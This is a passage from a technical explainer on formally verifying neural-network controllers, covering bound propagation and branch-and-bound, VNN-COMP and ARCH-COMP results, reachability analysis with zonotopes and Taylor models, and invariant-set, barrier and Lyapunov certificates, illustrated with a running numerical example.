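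When there are several inputs, the program must also choose which input's range to split. A simple rule is to halve the widest range. Another is to multiply the width of each range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then halve the range with the largest product. Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule, although it does not always help. A GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out while some pieces are still undecided, the program returns "unknown".

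SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how much the third step adds. It searches for counterexamples and bounds the box but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole difference.

### What each verdict means

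"Verified" means that the claim holds for every input in the box, including untested ones. The result applies only to that network with those weights, so engineers must repeat the check after retraining. It does not cover inputs outside the box or what the plant does with the output. It also depends on the verifier being correct, because most tools do not produce a proof that a separate program could check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

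A "falsified" result comes with a specific input that breaks the claim, and anyone can confirm this by running that input through the network. The result does not show that the control loop will fail, since the loop may never reach that input.

If the result is "unknown", the claim may be true but the bounds too loose to prove it, or it may be false and the search missed a counterexample. Engineers can then allow more time, shrink the box, weaken the claim or retrain the network.

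### How large a network verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on a contest with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. Eight teams entered and one withdrew.

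Each benchmark consists of *instances*, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and scores zero if it gives no answer.

α,β-CROWN won in 2025 with 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. All 124 that it failed to solve came from four image classification benchmarks. It won again in July 2026, when it solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. The two percentages are not a measure of progress, because the 2026 regular track took in seven of the previous year's nine extended benchmarks.

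The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | 100% |
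| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CORA | Image classification | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

The instances can differ from year to year, so small changes may be due to chance. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks also exclude instances that a basic bounding method could already prove, so the solved shares would be higher on an ordinary sample of images.

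The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its instances are to solve. The largest network in the contest, VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances in both years. Some of these instances allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have about 2,000 times fewer weights, yet more than a third of their instances remained unsolved.

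Verification tools can now readily check controllers with a few inputs. When researchers first checked the ten ACAS Xu properties, some instances took days and others never finished. The 2026 contest allowed about two minutes for each of the 186 instances, and three tools solved them all.

One of those three was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It came second overall with 3,108 solved instances, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

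### Incorrect results

The tools in the contest sometimes give wrong answers. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the regular track, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect. The organisers scored the 2025 contest twice, once with an exact check of each counterexample and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
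| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | did not enter | did not enter | 0 |

These totals include both false proofs and faulty counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network. Agate's total, for example, comes partly from a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

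SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples the network's outputs, refines the extremes it finds and treats them as bounds, so it can miss more extreme values elsewhere. It still solved every LinearizeNN instance in both years, which shows that a method can give correct answers without proving them.

The two ways of scoring differ because rounding can make a counterexample work on one computer and fail on another. For example, on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025, NNV received credit for 190 proofs under the exact check and came first. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples among the same instances, so at most 171 of the properties could be true. With the tolerance, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, which left 171.

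The organisers changed the rules for 2026 so that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no numerical tolerance when they run it in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output falls short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001 still earns points but cannot overturn a proof.

Some benchmarks also do little to expose errors. The ViT benchmark's designers removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "verified" would probably have scored well. ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances in 2026, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but this is weak evidence that ACT can verify transformers, especially as it made ten errors elsewhere. SoundnessBench is a stricter test because it contains planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result and eight of NeuralSAT's were on SoundnessBench.

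### What makes verification expensive

Each unstable neuron adds approximation error and may require another split. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows this effect by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The network in the running example similarly uses two unstable ReLUs to compute -0.7x, which needs none. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the ReluSplitter instances and the next best tool solved 35%. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance in a new, smaller set.

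A wider input box makes more neurons unstable because it widens the range of each z. This helps explain how a verifier can handle a huge image network when only a few pixels change, or when all of them change very slightly.

Splitting the input box becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving every range once produces 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² pieces for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image. Splitting inputs therefore suits controllers that read a few measurements, while verifiers of image networks usually split neurons.

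Transformers are also harder to bound because they multiply computed values together, and a product is harder to approximate than a ReLU. If x and y both range over [-1, 1], the linear bounds on their product at x = y = 0 are -1 and 1, although the true value is 0. Halving both ranges reduces the largest gap between the bounds from 2 to 0.5. Further splits keep shrinking the gap but never close it, whereas one split at zero makes a ReLU exact. The ViT networks have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Large language models use the same kind of layer and have billions of weights, so proofs of this kind are far from feasible for them.

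Some small networks with simple layers are also hard to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer and at most 35,000 weights. The 2026 contest had 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. NNV found all 50 solutions but could not prove that any of the other puzzles had no solution. Four other tools got all 100 right.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

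Engineers can also make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on individual examples. *Certified training* also computes bounds on the output over a small box of inputs around each example, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those bounds allow. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight. Training can use the bounds this way because they, like the output, have gradients with respect to the weights.

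The drawback is usually lower accuracy. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the right answer however the pixels change within a set limit. The table shows the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose brightness values run from 0 to 255.

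| Largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for the larger change took less time to check, even though their input boxes were four times as wide, but they misclassified over 40% of ordinary images. For the smaller change, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one on ordinary images but had lower certified accuracy. It may still be more robust. If every check that ran out of time had ended in a proof, its certified accuracy would have been 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network.

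Certified training also works for controllers. The α,β-CROWN team used it to train the drone controller in LSNC-ReLU and the Lyapunov function meant to prove the controller stable. The system has only 275 weights, including those of a small network that models the drone's physics. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of its 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. NNV and PyRAT found some of the counterexamples but proved none of the properties, so general-purpose verifiers can fail even on a tiny network trained for verification.

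## Proving that the loop stays within bounds for a fixed time

A bound on the network's output covers a single pass through the network. To prove that a loop stays within its limits for ten steps or five seconds, a tool also has to work out where those actions take the plant, for every allowed starting state at once. *Reachability analysis* does this by computing with sets of states instead of single runs. In each control period, the tool:

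1. bounds the actions the network can choose for any state in the current set,
2. applies the plant's equations to the set and those actions, which gives a new set containing every possible next state,
3. checks the new set against the limits and starts again from it.

The property holds if every set up to the last step avoids the unsafe states. The method is sound no matter how loose the sets are, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) give a short proof by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first set is the starting set, so it contains every state the loop can be in at step 0. If the set at one step contains every state the loop can be in at that step, the next set does the same for the next step, because the tool encloses the successors of all the states in the current set.

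Physical plants also move between actions. In the usual model, the controller reads the state once per period and holds its action until the next reading, and the tool has to enclose all the states in between. Clavière and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu was not fully sound because it computed the possible states only at separate instants.

### Ten steps of the running example

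Without disturbance, the running example is x' = 1.2x + u, with x starting in [-1, 1]. The network's exact output range is [-0.7, 0.7], and 1.2x ranges over [-1.2, 1.2]. Adding the two ranges gives [-1.9, 1.9] for the next state, but the true range is [-0.5, 0.5]. The next state could reach 1.9 only if x were 1 in the plant's equation and -1 at the network's input.

The next step starts from [-1.9, 1.9] and multiplies the range by 1.9 again. After ten steps the computed set is about ±613, while the true set has shrunk to about ±0.001. The error arises because the calculation ignores that u depends on x. A better network verifier would not help, because the bound on u is already exact for each box.

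A tool can keep that dependence by writing the bound on u as a line in x. The linear relaxation in the previous section gave u ≤ (-0.7α - 0.35)x + 0.35, for any α from 0 to 1. Adding 1.2x gives

x' ≤ (0.85 - 0.7α)x + 0.35

This line is highest at x = 1, where it equals 1.2 - 0.7α. Choosing α = 0 gives x' ≤ 1.2, and α = 1 gives x' ≤ 0.5, which is exact. For the network alone, α = 0 gave the exact maximum of u and α = 1 gave a bound twice as large as necessary, so choosing the relaxation that bounds u most tightly gives the loosest bound on x'.

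The reason is that u and x' peak at opposite ends of the interval. The action u is largest at x = -1, where α = 0 makes the bound exact. The next state x' is largest at x = 1, where the bound with α = 0 allows u = 0. With α = 1, the bound at x = 1 equals the true action, -0.7. This bound is very loose at x = -1, but that does no harm because 1.2x is -1.2 there, so the next state is at most 0.2.

The lower bounds mirror the upper ones, so each method multiplies the range by a fixed factor at every step. The table shows the largest possible size of x under each method.

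| Step | True set | x and u bounded separately | Line with α = 0 | Line with α = 0.5 | Line with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.61 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 24.8 | 2.49 | 0.44 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 613 | 6.19 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

A tool can find the right α automatically if it bounds the next state instead of the action. Li and colleagues do this by giving α,β-CROWN the plant and the network as one function from x to x'.

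With the disturbance of up to 0.1 added back, the line with α = 1 bounds the state within ±0.6 after one step and about ±0.201 after ten. Both bounds are exact. This proves that the state stays in [-1, 1] for those ten steps. Bounding x and u separately gives ±681 after ten steps.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

For a plant with several state variables, a set of states can be described by a *box*, which gives each variable its own range. Boxes are quick to compute with, but they cannot express a relation between variables, such as "the faster the car, the further along it is".

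A *zonotope* can express such relations. It consists of a centre plus a list of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own factor between -1 and 1. In the running example, let the state be x = ε₁. With α = 1, the network's output is u = -1.05ε₁ + 0.35ε₂, where ε₂ covers the relaxation error. Then

x' = 1.2ε₁ - 1.05ε₁ + 0.35ε₂ = 0.15ε₁ + 0.35ε₂

The terms in ε₁ mostly cancel because both come from the same state, and the result lies within ±0.5. A linear plant maps one zonotope exactly to another.

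A zonotope has flat sides, so it fits a curved set badly. A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of the factors, such as ε₁² or ε₁ε₂, so its sides can curve. Polynomial zonotopes can be added and multiplied exactly, but functions such as the sine or the sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve common in neural networks) need an approximation with an error term.

A *Taylor model* represents the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. For example, x - x³/6 approximates sin(x) with an error of at most |x|⁵/120. This bound is about 0.00026 for x within ±0.5 and 0.27 for x within ±2, so a set four times as wide has an error bound 1,024 times as large.

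Taylor models work better for the plant's equations than for the network. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), linear Taylor models approximate each layer separately, so errors accumulate, while higher-order ones take too much computation. The paper instead bounds the whole network backwards from its output with CROWN, the linear method behind α,β-CROWN. It also forces the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, so the network's output is a line plus an interval and fits back into the Taylor model. In the running example, the two lines already have the same slope when α = 1, and the action lies within -1.05x ± 0.35.

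### Why the errors accumulate

Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, which includes states that never occur. The tool has to enclose the successors of those states too.

Repeatedly enclosing a set of states in a simpler shape can by itself make the computed bounds far too wide. This is called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose a plant rotates a square set of states by 45° at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. If the tool replaces the set with such a box at every step, the box is 16 times too wide after eight steps, when the true square is back where it started. A zonotope avoids the problem in this example because it can rotate with the square.

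The errors don't necessarily make the computed set grow, because many control loops pull states together. In the running example, the relaxation multiplies the range by 1.2 - 0.7α at each step. If α is above 2/7, this factor is less than 1 and the computed set shrinks, even if more slowly than the true set. If α is below 2/7, the computed set grows and eventually exceeds any limit.

With curved functions, the balance can shift partway through a run, because the error rises steeply as the set widens. Xie and Alanwar measured this on TORA, a benchmark in which a neural network steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight on an arm. They compared two methods that differed only in how they approximate curved functions. One used Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate at the centre of the set, and the other used Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error more evenly. From the published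 starting set, both methods proved the property, and their sets agreed to eight digits.

They then made the starting set 82 times as wide. The two methods stayed within 10% of each other for five control steps. By step 9 the Taylor set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set, and at step 10 its width reached 196 and the proof failed. The Chebyshev set was never wider than 16, though that was still about eight times the width of the true set.

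Adding terms to the Taylor polynomial doesn't necessarily help, because the Taylor series of the standard sigmoid converges only within a distance of π from its centre. On the interval from -4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is wrong by at most 0.00044.

However, better polynomials cannot eliminate wrapping. In another of Xie and Alanwar's test systems, the true sets were never more than 1 wide and eventually shrank to a point, but the sets computed by both methods still blew up once the box carrying the error from step to step was about 1 wide.

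An alternative is to bound several steps as a single function instead of computing a new set after each one. This reduces wrapping, but the function gets deeper with every step it includes. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) proposes a method that takes single steps where it can and uses longer ones, up to a maximum length, only where the safety limits require more precision. The table compares it with three existing approaches.

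| System | State variables | Splitting the starting set | Many steps at once | Long and short steps on a fixed schedule | Rober's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | 2 | proved, 20.8 s | proved, 29.4 s | not proved, 1.8 s | proved, 3.1 s |
| Ground robot | 3 | proved, 540 s | not proved | not proved, 9.7 s | proved, 9.3 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | not proved | not proved | not proved, 35.4 s | proved, 32.5 s |

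### Splitting the starting set

Tools most often tighten loose sets by splitting the starting set into pieces, as in branch-and-bound, and following each piece separately.

How much splitting helps depends on the method. If a tool bounds x and u separately in the running example, each piece still becomes 1.9 times as wide at every step. The tool needs 1,227 pieces to keep every piece's range at most 1 wide after ten steps, and every further step multiplies that number by 1.9. A tool that represents u as a linear function of x needs only one cut, at x = 0. Each half then stays on its own side of zero, both neurons are stable, and the computed sets are exact for all ten steps.

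The computation needed grows as quickly with the number of state variables as with the number of network inputs. With twelve variables, halving every range once makes 4,096 pieces. To save work, Xie and Alanwar halved only the widest range each time. On one of their test systems, the Taylor method then needed 1.4 to 3 times as many runs as the Chebyshev method to cover the same starting sets.

A tool that computes less precise bounds can compensate by splitting the starting set into more pieces. In one benchmark, tools must determine whether a network swings a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for another half second. In 2025, NNV split the starting set into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds to prove that it does. JuliaReach used 12 pieces and took 11 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 0.6 seconds.

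### The 2026 competition

These pendulum results come from a yearly competition for tools that verify closed loops, held at the ARCH workshop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The organisers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the tools.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of once per period, so it is not in the table of selected results.

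| Benchmark | Time covered | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| TORA, staying in bounds | 20 s | 20 | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | 20 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
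| Navigation, ordinary controller | 6 s | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 6 s | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 500 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |

The tools also found real failures. The airplane benchmark has a starting state from which the aircraft leaves its limits within seven control steps, or 0.7 seconds. In VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved three of eight scenarios safe and found failures in the other five. The three proofs don't cover the full original problem, in which the pilot can choose between accelerations at each step. Both tools assumed that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks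 the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to bring a quadrotor to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. Twelve numbers describe the quadrotor's state, and six of them, its position and velocity, can start anywhere within ±0.4. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds. The shared server's published specification lists no GPU, and the lack of one may have slowed CROWN-Reach more than the other tools. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each of the six numbers starts within ±0.004, which reduces the volume of the starting set to a trillionth of the original.

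The cart-pole controller balances a pole by moving a cart, and after eight seconds it must hold the cart and the pole within 0.001 of their targets. The network has only five inputs and one output, but it acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run requires 500 passes through it. The organisers suggest that most tools fail because the control steps are so frequent. CORA succeeded after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

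In the spacecraft docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer. No tool has proved this for the full starting set. The organisers attribute this to the curved safety limit, the only one in the competition. The starting set also leaves little room for error. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft can be moving at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2% too loose there fails immediately. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

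In the Navigation benchmark, a robot has six seconds to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, the robust controller, comes from a training algorithm that adjusted the weights using whole sets of inputs instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the robust one.

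On this benchmark, the choice of training method mattered more than the choice of tool. According to Rober, one reason ordinary training causes trouble is that it rewards only performance, so the controller may steer the system very close to a limit, where even a slightly loose reachable set touches the unsafe states. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) addresses this by computing reachable sets at every training iteration and penalising the network when they break the safety requirements. This is slow, but training can use faster sets that aren't sound, because a sound check follows at the end. Rober's early version of such a shortcut, based on simulations, computed a set in 0.33 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds for a sound method.

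### Size limits and progress since 2025

Controllers in the competition have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and nine outputs, and the longest benchmark covers 40 seconds. Verifiers that check a single pass can handle some image networks with over 100 million weights, but in a loop the tool must pass a set through the network again at every step, along with the error accumulated so far.

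The 2025 round used the same benchmarks and hardware, so the results are comparable. All four returning tools reached the same verdict on every instance as the year before. NNV did not return, but the other tools had already solved everything it could solve. JuliaReach became much faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries. Its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and for TORA from 232 seconds to 66. The other tools' times barely changed on the hard problems. CROWN-Reach, for example, needed 3,485 seconds for the quadrotor in 2025 and 3,466 in 2026.

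Results also changed little the year before. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, count one more verified instance than in 2024. The competition probably understates progress in the field, since only a few teams enter and neither Rober's method nor the Chebyshev method took part. Still, no team has produced a full proof for cart-pole or docking in the last three rounds, even though the networks are tiny by current standards.

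### After the last step

A proof for a fixed time does not cover later steps. Suppose the plant in the running example starts within ±0.1, with no controller and no disturbance. Its state grows by 20% a step, so after 12 steps its magnitude is at most 0.89. A 12-step proof that the state stays in [-1, 1] would be correct, but the state can reach 1.07 at step 13.

In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the tools prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. By then the front car has slowed only from 32 to about 23 metres per second. The proof ends while both cars are still moving, so it does not show that the car behind can stop in time.

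A longer proof also covers only a fixed number of steps, and the sets may grow too large to be useful before the last one. Engineers can repeat the same proof from where it ended only if the final set lies inside the starting set. The quadrotor doesn't meet this condition, because it starts near an altitude of 0 and finishes near 1.

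## Proving that the system stays within bounds for ever

To cover all future time, engineers look for a set of states that the loop cannot leave. They check that every allowed starting state lies in the set, and that one step from any state in the set keeps the system in the set, whatever the disturbance. The first check puts the state in the set at step 0, and the second keeps it there at step 1, step 2 and every later step. This is a proof by induction, and the work it takes does not depend on how long the system runs.

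### Invariant sets

A set S is *invariant* if

f(x, π(x), w) is in S for every x in S and every allowed disturbance w.

If S contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system stays within its bounds for ever.

The running example, x' = 0.5x + w, takes [-1, 1] into [-0.6, 0.6] in one step, so [-1, 1] is invariant. More generally, one step takes [-r, r] into [-(0.5r + 0.1), 0.5r + 0.1], which fits inside [-r, r] only if r is at least 0.2. The smallest invariant interval is therefore [-0.2, 0.2]. A smaller one such as [-0.1, 0.1] fails because the state can move from 0.1 to 0.15.

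Loose bounds do less harm here than in a step-by-step proof, because only one step is computed and the error cannot accumulate. With α = 0.5, the linear relaxation puts the next state within ±0.95. The true limit is ±0.6, but ±0.95 is still inside [-1, 1], so the proof succeeds. The bounds still have to be reasonably tight. Bounding x and u separately gives ±2, which is too loose for the proof, and the relaxation with α = 0.5 cannot confirm any interval smaller than about ±0.67.

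The set of all safe states is often not invariant. A car one metre behind another and closing at 30 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no brakes can prevent the crash. An invariant set has to leave out such states, so it must relate distance to speed. Finding such a set is usually the hard part of the proof.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B describes an invariant set by a formula, as the states where B(x) ≤ 0. In discrete time, it must satisfy three conditions:

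- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses such conditions to guarantee that no run from an allowed start ever reaches an unsafe state. For the running example with bounds [-1, 1], B(x) = x² - 1 satisfies all three conditions.

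Many methods replace the third condition with the inequality B(x') ≤ λB(x), for some λ from 0 to 1. Setting λ = 1 forbids any rise in B, which is too strict for the example, because a disturbance can move the state from 0 to 0.1 and raise B from -1 to -0.99. Setting λ = 0.5 allows B to rise towards zero but not past it, and the inequality then holds for every state.

For a plant that follows a differential equation, f(x) gives the rate at which the state changes. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, keep the first two conditions and replace the third with

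∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which B changes along a run. Only the boundary needs checking, because B cannot go from negative to positive along a continuous path without passing through zero. A discrete loop can jump across the boundary, so its check has to cover the whole set.

If f includes a controller, the continuous version assumes that the controller reacts at every instant. A network that holds each action for a tenth of a second acts on an old reading for most of that time, so the proof has to account for the delay.

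A *control barrier function* concerns the plant before anyone has chosen a controller. By convention its sign is reversed, so h(x) ≥ 0 inside the set. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the usual condition is that wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

the maximum over allowed actions u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) is at least -γh(x),

where γ is a positive constant. With the best action, h may fall, but only slowly near the boundary, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. In discrete time, some allowed action must give h(x') ≥ (1 - γ)h(x) for every disturbance, with γ between 0 and 1. Either condition makes the set *control invariant*, which means that at least one sequence of allowed actions keeps the state inside it for ever.

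Suppose the motor in the running example can only apply actions between -0.3 and 0.3. From x = 1, the strongest push gives 1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9, and the disturbance can raise that to at most 1, so [-1, 1] is control invariant. If the limit is 0.2 instead, the state can reach 1.1 from x = 1, and the largest control-invariant interval shrinks to [-0.5, 0.5].

A control barrier function does not show that a particular network picks a suitable action. Engineers have to prove that separately or enforce it with a safety filter while the system runs.

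### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. The states with V(x) < ρ form a *level set*. Once the state enters this set, V stays below ρ, so the set is invariant. A proof of stability therefore also shows that the system stays within bounds.

Checking this with a network verifier raises a practical problem. Level sets usually have curved edges, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. An engineer could check that V falls everywhere in a surrounding box and then take the largest level set inside it. According to Li and colleagues, this is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists, because V may rise near the corners of the box, outside the level set. They instead put the level set into the condition itself. For every x in the box, the verifier must prove that

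(V(x') ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) and x' is in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The proof that this is enough takes three lines. Take any x in the box with V(x) < ρ. The second alternative is false, so the first must hold. The next state is therefore in the box, and V(x') ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) < ρ, so it is in the level set too. The requirement that x' stays in the box matters because V might also be low somewhere outside, where the verifier has checked nothing.

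In the running example with a motor limit of 0.3 and no disturbance, the loop now clips the network's action to the range from -0.3 to 0.3. The state moves closer to zero whenever 0 < |x| < 1.5, but from x = 1.6 it grows to 1.62. Take V(x) = |x| and the box [-2, 2]. The check over the whole box fails because V rises near the ends, but the combined condition holds with ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1. This is because every state with |x| < 1 satisfies |x'| ≤ 0.9|x|, and all other states in the box satisfy V(x) ≥ ρ.

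A disturbance means that V can't fall at every step, since even at the resting point a push can raise it. Li and colleagues therefore give a version in which the disturbance may add up to ν to V at each step:

V(x') ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + ν.

The level set is still invariant if ν/κ ≤ ρ. In the original running example, |x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1, so κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1. The condition becomes ρ ≥ 0.2, so the smallest invariant interval is again |x| ≤ 0.2.

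In continuous time, a run that leaves a level set by increasing V must pass through every value of V along the way. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) therefore proves a level set invariant by showing that V falls in a band of states just outside it, and the band can be arbitrarily thin. If the level set touches the wall of the box, the verifier must also show that the plant never moves outwards through the wall.

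### Searching for a certificate

The oldest automatic method relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For B(x) = x² - 1 in the running example, multiplying out gives

0.5B(x) - B(x') = (0.5x - w)² + 0.5 - 2w².

The square is at least zero, and since |w| is at most 0.1, the remaining terms sum to at least 0.48. So B(x') ≤ 0.5B(x) for every state, as the barrier condition with λ = 0.5 requires. *Sum-of-squares programming* automates this by using an optimiser to choose the coefficients of B and the squares together, so the search for a certificate also produces its proof.

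This works well when everything is a polynomial, as in the example once the network simplifies to -0.7x. Most networks don't simplify, so an engineer would first have to replace them with polynomials and account for the error. The user also has to choose carefully which terms B may contain, according to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025).

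Another option is to train a neural network to be the certificate. Networks can take more complicated shapes than low-degree polynomials, but training fits only the states it samples, and a certificate has to be right everywhere. The usual remedy is a loop, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

1. Train a candidate on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions.
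2. Run a verifier that looks for a violation anywhere in the state space.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves there are none, the candidate is a certificate.

The two approaches can also be combined. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, train the candidate certificate and check it using sum-of-squares.

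The loop may never end, even when a certificate exists. Suppose the running example starts within ±0.1 and the learner first proposes the interval [-0.1, 0.1]. The verifier finds that the state can reach 0.15. If the learner widens the interval just enough to include each counterexample, it next proposes ±0.15, ±0.175 and ±0.1875, approaching ±0.2 for ever without reaching it. A learner that leaves some margin and proposes ±0.3 succeeds at once, because any state within ±0.3 is within ±0.25 after one step.

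Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning safe neural network controllers with barrier certificates*, trained the controller and the barrier function at the same time. This gives the search for a barrier function more freedom, because the function no longer has to fit a fixed controller that wasn't designed to be verified. *Two-Stage Learning* trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function and checks the result with α,β-CROWN.

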